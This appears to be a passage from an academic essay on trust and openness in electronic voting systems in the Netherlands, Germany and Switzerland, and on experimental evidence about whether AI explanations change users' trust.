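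| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Internet voting for Dutch citizens abroad, who could also vote by post: trust is possible, and users have some grounds for it | A used car; the British voting pilots in practice: trust is possible, but users have to accept risks they can't examine |
| **No choice** | A compulsory identity card with published code: users may gain or lose confidence, but they have no decision to make | The Dutch voting machines of the 1990s: confidence, as long as nothing disturbs it |

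The Dutch voting system for citizens abroad was only partly open. Voters could see whether it had counted their vote, which they could not do with a postal ballot, so an official at the interior ministry considered it more transparent than voting by post.

Between 2000 and 2007, local authorities in Britain tested new ways of voting in real elections. Pieters contrasts these pilots with the Dutch machines because voters in the pilots could choose which voting method to use. He thought that explaining the systems to them could therefore help create trust. If an investigation found a system untrustworthy, the government could leave it out of the next pilot.

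But voters had little information for judging the system. The Open Rights Group called electronic voting a "black box system" that hid the recording and counting of votes from voters. In South Bucks, the supplier's technical staff had instructions not to speak to observers. Returning officers, who run elections, said they didn't know what was happening. One authority received bids on 19 January 2007 and chose a supplier three days later, with more than £1 million of public money at stake. Britain had no certification process, and an official from the Association of Electoral Administrators told Pieters and van Haren that the authorities were "totally reliant" on the suppliers' technical people.

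The government also offered the choice for a different reason from the one Pieters had in mind. The interviews show that it mainly hoped to raise turnout by letting people vote in whatever way suited them. It was asking them to compare the systems' convenience, which anyone can judge without knowing how the systems work. One interviewee argued that electronic voting shouldn't be "too secure", because it would be unfair if some ways of voting were safer than others. If the authorities had made them all equally safe, voters would have had no security reason to prefer one, but they would have had to take the authorities' word that the systems were equally safe.

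Having an alternative is not quite enough for trust in Luhmann's sense. A voter who chose to vote online because it was convenient, and never thought that it might fail, had confidence rather than trust.

In South Bucks, people who had registered to vote remotely and then ran into difficulties could not vote at the polling station instead. The government later claimed that voters in the pilots had kept the option of a paper ballot, but the Open Rights Group disputed this.

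Elections also limit what an individual choice can achieve. A buyer can avoid the risk of a used car by rejecting it, but when a voter chooses paper over the internet, she protects the secrecy of her own vote while other people's electronic votes still count towards the result. Another of the experts noted that offering several ways of voting removes the single point of failure but gives attackers more targets. An attack on the internet system could put the wrong candidate in office for everyone, including those who voted on paper. For them, this is a danger rather than a risk, because nothing they chose exposed them to it. They could avoid it only through a decision about how the whole election works, which no voter makes alone.

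Britain eventually made such a decision. According to a parliamentary briefing by White, the Electoral Commission recommended in August 2007 that the government hold no more pilots until it had a clear plan for changing elections. Savani and Fisher, in *Are British voters ready for i-voting?*, list the UK among the countries that tried internet voting and did not adopt it. In a sense, this was the pragmatic course that Pieters thought possible where voters have alternatives. But the alternatives didn't necessarily preserve confidence in elections. *Treating voters as an afterthought?*, a study of the British reforms, concludes that their main legacy was probably to reduce that confidence. The reforms included postal voting, which led to a fraud scandal in Birmingham in 2004, so the electronic pilots may have caused only part of the damage.

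### People subject to decisions they did not choose

AI systems often affect people who had no say in adopting them. A company might use one to score job applicants, or a welfare office might use one to decide who gets benefits. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* applies Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to these cases. The manager who introduces the system takes a risk, but its mistakes are a danger to the applicants, because they made no decision they could regret. Since trust in Luhmann's sense involves taking a risk, the paper concludes that it is "meaningless" to expect such people to trust AI.

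The paper illustrates risk-taking with a sixteenth-century sailor who crosses the Atlantic and may meet pirates. He takes that risk only if he knows about pirates and is free to stay ashore. A slave forced to sail doesn't take it, because others made the decision. The sailor does not need to know how the ship works, which again supports the view that trust depends on free choice rather than on inspecting the system.

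New options can turn dangers into risks. Once umbrellas are easy to buy, someone who leaves home without one risks getting wet, whereas before she could only put up with the rain. An applicant might likewise be taking a risk if the company offered her a human decision instead. But the alternative would have to be real. She would hardly be free to choose a human review that took six months if her rent was due.

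The Dutch voters were in much the same position as the applicants. Local authorities decided whether people voted on machines or on paper, so only the authorities could trust the machines. If openness is meant to support a choice, the party that makes the choice needs it most, whether that is a town council, a hospital or an employer. Openness to that party isn't enough to protect everyone else, because its interests may differ from theirs. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* gives the example of a health insurer that scores people's risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies had certified the program, a customer could reasonably worry that the insurer profits from scores that are too high.

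The paper calls this attitude healthy distrust, a wariness towards a particular use of AI that is partly rational and partly emotional. People can have good reason for it even if the program meets every technical requirement. They may still have to follow the program's results because of rules at work or because they need the benefits.

This doesn't fit easily with the paper's use of Luhmann. If people who have no choice can't trust, it isn't obvious why they can distrust. Luhmann writes of people deciding between trust and distrust, and he thinks those who can't opt out are left with unhappiness and complaint. The paper avoids the difficulty by broadening distrust beyond decisions, but it could broaden trust in the same way. "Meaningless" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it does follow that a company can't ask for trust in Luhmann's sense from people it has given no choice,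 however much it tells them about the program.

### Consent and responsibility

Pieters thinks a user shares responsibility for what happens if she decides to use a computer system, or to act on its advice, after its designers have explained the security measures and the remaining risks. He treats her decision as a form of informed consent, the idea that a patient should authorize a treatment herself after someone has explained it to her.

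At one point he goes further, writing that such a user can't hold the designers responsible for security failures, although he notes that the law may differ. This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the idea of shared responsibility, and it also seems wrong. Someone who buys a used car knowing that it may be defective may regret her choice, but she can still demand her money back if the seller has tampered with the odometer.

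Pieters thinks a more modest explanation can be enough for AI. A doctor who uses an expert system remains responsible for the diagnosis as long as she has a reasonable way to tell whether it is sensible, and the system's reasons may give her one. He worries that she could otherwise blame the computer for her own decisions. He classifies the system's reasons as an explanation-for-confidence, but a doctor who compares them with her own knowledge and could reject the advice is making a choice, so by Luhmann's definition she can trust the advice without knowing how the system produced it.

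Consent can also fail when people get too much information. Pieters warns of "uninformed dissent", in which superfluous details make people suspicious, so they refuse a system they would have accepted if they had understood it. A voter who receives a list of forty theoretical attacks on a voting machine, with no indication of how likely they are, might well prefer paper for bad reasons. Too much information can also lead to uninformed consent, as when people routinely accept pages of terms and conditions they haven't read. Someone has to decide which details are superfluous, and a supplier making that decision will be tempted to leave out the ones that might drive customers away.

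Pieters thinks that where people have no choice, creating confidence is more important than explaining the risks. He applies this to the Dutch government, which long insisted that nothing was wrong with its voting machines, even after critics had challenged their security. He calls this response "sensible" because citizens could not choose another system.

The judgement is hard to defend. Citizens had no alternative because public authorities hadn't given them one, so the government was using a restriction it could have lifted as a reason to say less. People who are reassured and later learn that the critics were right will also have reason to doubt the next assurance. Duenas-Cid describes how the system collapsed in 2006 and 2007, which suggests that the strategy didn't even preserve confidence for long. Pieters's own rule also counts against the judgement. He writes that if reassurance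 doesn't satisfy users and they still want to consider alternatives, the system should be able to offer an explanation of how it works, and the Dutch critics were by then asking for one.

People may also be entitled to an explanation whether or not they have a choice. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. If a program rejects a woman's loan application, she may find from this information that it used the wrong income figure and contest the decision, though she can't use it to decide whether to rely on the program, because the bank already has. A citizen with a compulsory identity card could take a flaw in the published code to a journalist, a court or her member of parliament. Openness is useful to both women even though neither is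 in a position to trust. Pieters overlooks this when he writes that an explanation-for-trust is useful only if people have alternatives.

A further objection is that his account of consent moves the blame to users, who often have the least control. The Open Rights Group complained that the 2007 pilots had given suppliers power without the matching responsibility. If a warning on the voting website had been enough to make voters responsible too, the suppliers could have kept control and passed on even more of the blame. Consent couldn't cover the damage in an election anyway, because a voter may accept the risk that someone reads her own vote but has no authority to accept a false result on behalf of her neighbours.

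Being offered a choice can be a burden. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* observes that once a prenatal test is available, expectant parents have to decide whether to take it, and ignoring it amounts to refusing it. Luhmann similarly argued that liberalism makes individuals responsible for choosing whom to trust and tends to neglect how much they have to take for granted to participate. A patient offered a choice between two diagnostic programs might reasonably prefer that her hospital had ruled out the bad one.

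Pieters anticipates some of this. He insists that designers remain responsible even when users consent, because designers have to build systems that encourage responsible behaviour, and users can behave responsibly only if they get the right explanations. So a supplier that buried a serious risk in a long document could not blame the voter who missed it. But he doesn't say what happens when a designer clearly explains a risk that could have been removed cheaply. It would be odd if a manufacturer could escape blame for a weak lock by labelling it weak. A more defensible rule would be that a user's consent covers only risks that she understood and could realistically have avoided, that fall mainly on her, and that the designer had good reason to leave in place.

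## What opening electronic voting systems revealed

A user can accept a risk only after somebody has found it. In the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, outsiders challenged voting systems that the authorities were using or about to use, and all three countries then gave those systems up. If Pieters is right, opening a system will reveal its risks as well as its workings, and trust or distrust will then replace people's confidence. The three cases support the first prediction much better than the second, because most of the evidence concerns what governments and courts did rather than what voters thought.

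### The Dutch machines

Dutch law had allowed voting machines since 1965, and from 1994 the government actively promoted electronic ones. According to Jacobs and Pieters, local authorities liked them because they seemed modern, gave quick results and reduced the number of polling stations. In 2006, Pieters proposed six hypotheses for why hardly anyone objected. Two of them, the familiar ritual and the impression that the machines only automated the old procedure, concern what stayed the same for voters. The other four concern what people knew and paid attention to:

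- Confidence in the government was fairly high, and people extended it to the systems the government proposed.
- People asked whether computers were safe, not whether they were secure. They knew that calculators were reliable, and probably nobody had ever attacked one.
- Voters cared more about the overall result than about what happened to their own vote.
- Experts were not yet good at assessing the risks of computer systems, so they could not easily point them out.

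The hypothesis about voters' own votes predicted that if people began to ask whether a machine might steal or reveal their vote, they would notice how little of the machine they could see, and their confidence would probably fall.

The machines had already drawn some complaints. In 1998, candidates in 31st place on their party's list had an advantage because the machine showed them at the top of a second column, next to the party leaders. Critics later requested the source code under the freedom of information law, but their request failed because the code belonged to the manufacturer. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, add that in 2004 an official Irish commission described how someone could replace the program in the Nedap machines that Ireland had bought. When Dutch members of parliament asked about this, the responsible minister answered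 that the Irish situation was fundamentally different.

Rop Gonggrijp founded a campaign group called "We don't trust voting computers" in the summer of 2006. The group borrowed a Nedap machine from one municipality in August and bought two more from another in September. It had neither the manufacturer's agreement nor the source code, so it spent about a month working out how the program functioned by studying the machines. The group presented its results on national television on 4 October, seven weeks before a general election.

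The group had found two main weaknesses. Anyone who had brief access to a machine before an election could replace its program with one that falsified the count, and almost nobody would be able to tell. A receiver several metres away could also pick up radio signals from the machine that revealed something about how a person was voting. The group also made a machine play chess, after a supplier had said he would like to see that. This showed that the voting machine was an ordinary computer that would do whatever its program specified.

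Opening the machine also revealed some strengths. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe the software as very well written. It kept four copies of each vote, with codes for correcting errors, and they saw no practical way to reconstruct the order in which people had voted. So the machine was fairly safe in Pieters's sense but not secure. The 1997 requirements also favored safety, since most of them concerned correct operation under normal circumstances. According to *Netherlands*, by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organization that supports elections abroad, the group concluded that the machine met the legal requirements but that those requirements did not address security. TNO's approval may therefore have been accurate, but a voter who heard only about the approval could not have known how little it covered.

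The government replaced the program chips with ones that nobody could reprogram, put seals on all the machines and asked the intelligence service to study the radio signals. The service found a much worse problem in a different, touch-screen model from the former state printing company Sdu. Someone outside the polling station might have been able to reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters. Many of them lived in Amsterdam, which had introduced electronic voting only that spring, according to NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*.

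The minister also set up two commissions. The first looked into the past and reported in April 2007, under a title that translates as "Voting machines: an orphaned file". It found that the government had too little expertise, depended too much on outside parties and had ignored earlier warnings. It also questioned TNO's role, because TNO had both helped design the machines and tested them. The second commission reported in September. It proposed that voters use a machine that only printed their choice. They would check the paper and put it in a ballot box, and another machine would count the votes.

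This plan also failed because of radio signals. Engineers built a shielded printer, but it weighed almost 100 kg, and testing thousands of printers individually seemed unworkable. In May 2008 the government decided to return to paper. It hoped to let poll workers enter the paper votes into a machine for counting, but parliament rejected that as well. In *Combatting electoral traces*, Pieters calls the radio problem the crucial issue in the decision to abandon the machines and notes that other countries do not seem bothered by it.

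This complicates the Dutch case as a test. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld picked up the radio signals from an unmodified machine, so a tester who never opened it could have found the same weakness if she had counted radio signals as part of its behaviour. Only the discovery that the program could be replaced concerned the machine's inside, and the government believed it had fixed that by changing the chips. The outcome still fits Pieters's prediction about voters' own votes quite well, because the weakness that ended machine voting threatened the secrecy of those votes.

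Outsiders opened the Dutch machine, though its manufacturer had not designed it for that. What happened to people's confidence is less clear, because Jacobs and Pieters cite no opinion surveys and establish only the political outcome. They call the new chips a questionable solution but remark that "the public bought it", and most people did vote on Nedap machines that November. Both were also close to the events. Jacobs served on one of the commissions and later led the technical study of the radio signals, and Pieters worked at the interior ministry from September 2007 to July 2008.

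Dutch internet voting ended at about the same time, although one of its systems, RIES, was designed to allow outside checks. About 120,000 people used it to vote in regional water board elections in 2004. RIES published enough data for outsiders to recount the votes, and Radboud University Nijmegen confirmed the official result every time. The water boards wanted to use it again in 2008, just after the government had abolished the machines in polling stations, and parliament demanded an independent evaluation. The security company Fox-IT found further weaknesses, and the water boards dropped internet voting.

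### The German judgment

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the federal election of 2005. A federal testing institute had examined sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release its reports or the manufacturer's documents, saying they contained company secrets. Two citizens challenged the use of the machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found that both the machines and the regulation that allowed them violated the constitution.

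The most detailed evidence about the inside of the machines came from abroad. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had worked with the Dutch campaign group and referred the court to that group's study. According to the study, the Dutch model differed only slightly from the German ones. The ministry replied that no election was absolutely secure and that the machines carried no greater risks than paper. It argued that an attacker would have to know how each local authority stored its machines, and that it would go too far to require that anyone be able to verify an election down to its technical details.

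The court relied on the principle that elections must be public, so it did not need to decide who was right about the machines' security. It derived this principle from three parts of the constitution. In a democracy, a parliament is legitimate only if voters can see for themselves that the election was lawful. In a republic, elections are the shared concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is a task for citizens as well as officials. Under the rule of law, people must be able to see how the state exercises its power. The court concluded that each citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge.

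The court gave two reasons why computers need particular precautions. Nobody can see the calculation from outside, so errors are hard to recognize. A fault in one program can also affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying a paper election on that scale would take a great deal of effort and would probably be detected. Voters therefore have to be able to check that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. A message on the display or a printed total is not enough. As possible solutions, the court mentioned machines that print each vote for the voter to check and systems that scan a ballot the voter has marked.

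The court also considered whether the authorities could make up for secrecy by publishing the test reports and the source code. It thought this would contribute little. Only specialists can evaluate such documents, and the documents describe a stage long before anyone votes.

For elections, the court therefore rejected Pieters's balance between expert trust and public confidence, however good the experts are. A machine could meet the court's standard only if it produced paper votes that citizens could count, whether its code was secret or published. In this respect the court was closer to those who judge a system by its behaviour, but it wanted ordinary citizens to check the election itself instead of a sample machine.

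Pieters could answer that a paper vote is an explanation-for-trust that everyone can understand. But he would probably object to the court treating paper voting as something citizens can already follow, because he thought people had merely stopped noticing its risks. The court also made an exception to its principle for postal voting, which the public can monitor much less well, because it allows more people to vote.

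The court speaks of citizens' "well-founded trust" in elections. This is closer to well-founded confidence than to trust in Luhmann's sense, because it doesn't require a choice. Even if a Nedap machine had met the court's standard and let voters check the count, they would have had no other way to vote at that polling station.

The court let the election result stand and ruled against the machines without finding that they had miscounted any votes. Its judgment established what German citizens are entitled to check, but it isn't evidence of whether those two million voters had lost confidence in the machines.

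### The Swiss system

Swiss authorities themselves arranged to open their internet voting system to the public, unlike the Dutch and German authorities with their voting machines. Jacobs and Pieters report that the Dutch government did publish code from the internet voting system that citizens abroad used in 2004, but only part of it, and only after the election. In Switzerland, the national postal company, Swiss Post, offered a system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Federal rules required Swiss Post to publish the source code of a new version that cantons hoped to offer to more of their voters. It did so in February 2019 and invited hackers to attack the system.

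Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a serious flaw in the code meant to expose cheating. The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. The server doing this then had to produce a mathematical proof that it had not added, removed or changed any votes. Because of the flaw, a dishonest operator could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. Swiss Post said it had known about the error since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Researchers then found another flaw in the version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the next national vote and gave up the system in the summer.

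It took over development, published the code and documentation of the redesigned system from 2021, and paid people who reported flaws. Trials resumed in 2023. The Federal Chancellery's *Media releases e-voting* record licences for Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau that year, and for a limited part of the electorate in Graubünden from March 2024. These were still the only four of the 26 cantons running trials in early 2026, according to a press report quoted in Briefly's *Swiss e-vote snafu leaves 2048 ballots unreadable*. The trials were mainly meant for citizens abroad, because their postal votes take so long to arrive.

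On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, Basel-Stadt warned the other authorities that it might have lost access to the administrator password for its electronic ballot box. A draft review, *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), describes how the cantons, Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery activated their joint crisis plan but could not recover the password. The canton's official results, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), record 2,048 electronic votes as unreadable and uncounted. About 10,300 citizens abroad had been entitled to vote online there, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), so roughly a fifth of them lost their vote.

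Swissinfo reported that the public prosecutor had opened a criminal investigation, citing an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of 2026, while the other cantons were to continue theirs.

This failure shows how much it matters which black box somebody opens. The canton could not produce the password to the ballot box, so the encryption that protected the votes from outsiders also prevented the canton from reading them. Someone who read all the published code could have learned that the ballot box needed a password, but not whether the canton would be able to produce it. The password was part of the wider network of officials and procedures that Latour had in mind, which the 2021 publication had not opened to the same extent.

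The Swiss authorities came closer to trust in Luhmann's sense than the Dutch ones had. They had seen one system fail, they had paper and postal voting to fall back on, and they chose to try again with a small group of voters. The other cantons carried on after the Basel failure, which is roughly what Pieters would expect of authorities that trust a system. But they may simply have regarded the lost password as Basel's own mistake. Shortly after the failure, Swissinfo wrote that Basel and the supporters of online voting faced a potential loss of trust, but this was a prediction rather than a measurement of what voters felt.

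### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a system's weaknesses informs attackers as well as voters. Cryptographers traditionally answer this worry with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that designers of a military cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works, so its security should depend only on the key. An army can change its key quickly, but replacing the whole system after the enemy has captured a copy is much harder.

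Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, but it doesn't require them to publish the design. Nedap apparently had not designed its machine to withstand such an attacker. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld concluded that the machine's security relied almost entirely on secrecy, which ended when two municipalities parted with their machines. The principle also makes the key extremely important, as Basel-Stadt found out.

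The principle doesn't settle whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in the 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions publication helps both equally. He started from a model of how testing makes software more reliable.

Suppose that each bug *i* has a small probability Eᵢ of causing a failure in any single test. The probability that it is still undetected after *t* random tests is then

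e^(−Eᵢt)

Testers soon find the obvious bugs and remove them, while the obscure ones remain. At any time, most failures come from bugs with a probability near 1/t, because testers have already removed the more obvious ones and the more obscure ones rarely cause trouble. In a large program with many bugs, the probability E that the next test will fail is therefore approximately

E ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

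Now suppose that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code. If the developers tested the system with the code and an attacker has to work without it, her chance of finding a flaw in one attempt drops to K/(λt). Secrecy has helped the defenders. But if they also did all their testing without the code, their *t* tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests with it, so

E ≈ K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

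and λ cancels out.

For example, suppose finding flaws takes five times as long without the code (λ = 5), and that after 10,000 hours of testing with the code, an attacker who also has it needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. If neither side has the code, 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with it. The remaining flaws are then easier to find, so an attacker with the code would need only about 2,000 hours. Without it, she needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

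Some readers took this as a claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson rejected that reading in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, where he compared his result with a theorem that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile phone licences raised hugely different amounts because conditions were not ideal. Such a theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. The table lists the main assumptions in Anderson's model and applies them to the voting systems described above, which he did not discuss.

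| Assumption | How it can fail | In the voting cases |
|---|---|---|
| The system has enough bugs for statistics to apply | A single design flaw decides everything | Anyone with brief access could replace the Nedap program, and more testing would not have gradually removed this weakness |
| Bugs are independent of one another | One published attack leads to many others, as happened with the processors that protect cash machine PINs | The same program ran on thousands of machines, so an attack on one would work on the rest |
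| Testers find bugs at random | Attackers choose where to look, and evaluators paid by the vendor often find less than hostile outsiders | TNO checked the machine against the legal requirements, while the campaign group looked for ways to cheat |
| Developers fix bugs as soon as someone finds them | Vendors wait, and IBM once tended to fix bugs in its mainframes the eighth time someone reported them | The Dutch minister dismissed the Irish findings of 2004, and Scytl left a known error in its code for two years |

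Some of these failures favour the attacker whether or not the system is open. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the bug the attacker found first.

Anderson also reports an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that disclosing bugs could do more harm than good. If bugs are this numerous and independent, fixing one hardly makes the program harder to attack, but publishing it makes every unpatched copy very easy to attack. This worry applies less to voting machines than to home computers, because the authorities know where the machines are and usually have months between elections to repair them. The worry is more serious when somebody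 publishes a flaw shortly before people vote, as the Dutch group did.

Electronic voting also differs from Anderson's model because ordinary use barely tests the machines. In his model, tens of thousands of customers try out a commercial program before its release, and together they soon contribute more testing than the developers who can read the code. Customers notice when a program crashes, but a voter can't notice that a machine has given her vote to someone else, so years of elections add almost nothing to *t*. An attacker who gets hold of a machine can change the program at home and see at once whether it alters votes. The campaign group obtained three machines in about two weeks. For voting systems that leave no independent record, secrecy therefore probably hinders defenders more than attackers.

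Timing also matters. Swiss researchers and their foreign colleagues found the shuffling flaw before the new version went into use, so attackers had nothing to exploit. The Dutch group published its study when about 8,000 Nedap machines were due to be used in an election. But the Irish report had discussed replacing the program two years earlier, where attackers could read it, so it was mainly Dutch voters and politicians who learned something new in 2006. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld defended publication on similar grounds, arguing that a weakness in a voting system can affect all of society and that the people affected have a right to decide for themselves how far to trust the system.

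### Two readings of the Dutch collapse

One could say that the campaign group destroyed a working confidence by exposing risks, as Pieters had warned earlier that year. For more than ten years, most people had accepted the results without complaint, and nobody had shown that anyone had rigged an election. The ministry pointed out that a few false votes would hardly affect the result in a proportional system. The deciding factor was a radio problem that other countries ignore. The Dutch then went back to paper voting, which gave slower results and had its own weaknesses, such as the collecting of proxy votes.

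On the other reading, the group showed that people should never have had confidence in the machines. Jacobs and Pieters take roughly this view, writing that the machines were reliable enough for confidence but not trustworthy enough to survive a critical comparison with paper. The official inquiry supports them, since it found that the government lacked the expertise to judge the machines and had ignored warnings about them.

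The two readings share most of the facts but differ on whether confidence in elections is worth protecting for its own sake. Protecting it has some value, because an election can settle a dispute only if the losing side accepts the result. But that confidence would have been just as useful to someone who had falsified the count. The absence of proven fraud is weak evidence, because the machines kept no independent record that could have revealed it. The ministry's point about small numbers of votes depends on an attacker reaching only a few machines, but the campaign group had also found security problems at the places where municipalities stored them.

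Both readings may also overstate the effect of opening the machine. The Irish commission had revealed much the same risk in 2004, and almost nothing happened in the Netherlands. In 2006 the group examined the Netherlands' own machines, presented the results on television shortly before an election and threatened legal action. Jacobs and Pieters argue that it mattered most that the group presented paper and electronic voting as fundamentally different. People had seen the machine as just a newer version of the ballot paper, so there was nothing to choose between. Once they saw two separate systems, somebody had to choose, and the machine had to earn trust. This explanation fits Luhmann's theory well, but we can't separate the effect of the comparison from that of the publicity or the legal threat from a single case.

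The claim that the confidence was misplaced seems better supported, because it rests on weaknesses the group demonstrated, whereas nobody has shown how far public confidence fell. The other reading is right that the way the risks came out did harm, but much of that harm came from the delay. If the minister had ordered an examination of the Dutch machines after the Irish report, the authorities would have had about two years, instead of seven weeks, to choose between repairing them and returning to paper.

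## Whether explanations change the trust of people who use AI

Nobody measured how far Dutch voters' confidence fell in 2006, but researchers who study AI can measure the effect of an explanation by giving it to one group of users and not to another. Their experiments bear on two of Pieters's predictions: that an explanation fails if it gives the wrong amount of detail, and that trust survives a failure better than confidence does. They provide a fair amount of evidence about the first prediction but very little about the second, mostly because they end before users have to deal with the consequences of a failure.

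### Expert systems, essay grades and apartment prices

MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on infections in the 1970s, described its reasoning partly to make users more confident in it. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three types of explanation. A trace listed the program's steps, a justification gave the reasons behind them, and a strategy described its overall plan. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications had the greatest effect. This fits Pieters's account, which links justification to confidence, although twenty people are too few for a firm conclusion.

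*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how the amount of detail in an explanation affects trust. The idea came from a large university class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. Students were upset until the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, and they became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

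The experiment took place in an online course where 103 learners graded one another's essays. Each learner also graded her own essay, which showed the grade she expected. Kizilcec randomly assigned 39 learners to see only their final grade. Another 34 also read that an algorithm had corrected the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy, and the remaining 30 saw the individual grades and corrections as well. All then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Each learner's trust score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

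| What the learner saw | Grade clearly lower than expected | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners gave their highest trust ratings when they had read only about the procedure. Among the other learners, the explanation made no clear difference, which fits Pieters's view that confident users don't need one. But each average in the table comes from only about 17 people. The trust score also includes how well learners thought they understood the process, so a confusing explanation would lower it even if nobody thought worse of the grades.

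The most detailed explanation may not have failed, either. Learners who got the short version read that the algorithm removed bias, while those who got the long one could see what their peers had actually done. A learner who found good reasons there to doubt her grade was justified in giving a lower rating.

This experiment comes closest to testing trust after a failure, and it suggests that an explanation can soften a disappointment. But the learners got the explanation together with the bad news, while Pieters's prediction was about people who had understood the risks beforehand.

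*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined what people do as well as what they say. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others, and only some could see its formula.

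People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. To find out who would notice a mistake, the researchers ended the first experiment with an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices ten times lower, gave the same result.

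This is a problem for Pieters, because anyone could have seen from the formula that the model added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the visible formula then corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when participants read a note that the apartment had an unusual layout, so one sentence about where the model might go wrong helped people more than the formula did.

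None of this shows how people treat a model after it has failed. In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### Why explanations do not reliably raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust (0.194 elsewhere in the paper). Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They describe the correlation as moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use.

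The average also hides large differences. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences and not chance. Their estimate of how widely the true correlations vary (τ² = 0.009) corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie within

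0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095

or between about 0.01 and 0.38. A designer who adds an explanation could therefore see almost no change in trust or quite a noticeable one. A correlation also can't show that the explanations caused the trust.

Most of the studies used questionnaires, and the analysis focuses on AI that does not generate text or images. Atf and Lewis define trust in terms of confidence and predictability, so their result is weak evidence about trust in Luhmann's sense. They also use the word for two quite different aims. "Trust enforcement" presents selected information to make people trust a system, while "trust empowerment" gives them everything relevant and lets them decide. Empowerment may well reduce trust if the system is bad.

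*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* compared the effects of showing people how a model works and telling them how its predictions turned out. Only feedback on results reliably raised trust. This favours the view that people can base their trust on tested behaviour, although neither kind of information did much to improve their own predictions.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, had already questioned what they call the explainability-trust hypothesis, the assumption that explainability is a suitable way to promote trust. They found it throughout the literature, often without evidence, while several experiments had found that explanations had no effect or a negative one. They suggest three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust:

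- The person already trusts the system as much as she can.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
- She can't understand the explanation or use it to judge the system.

Pieters would expect trust to drop whenever an explanation reveals a system's flaws. A drop in trust may therefore mean that the explanation worked, and a study that records only the drop can't show whether it worked or just confused people. In a separate essay, Atf and Lewis suggest that trust might also drop because people suspect the explanation is meant to manipulate them.

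Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for trustworthiness instead of trust. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and she would be justified in believing that it does. A new program for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it and so has no grounds for believing that it works.

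They argue on practical grounds that engineers can improve a system and supply evidence about it, but have little influence over users' prejudices or what their friends say. They also make the moral argument that a racist program in a courtroom does harm whether or not the judge trusts it. Finally, they expect users to lose trust in a bad system when it fails, while a good one can earn trust through experience.

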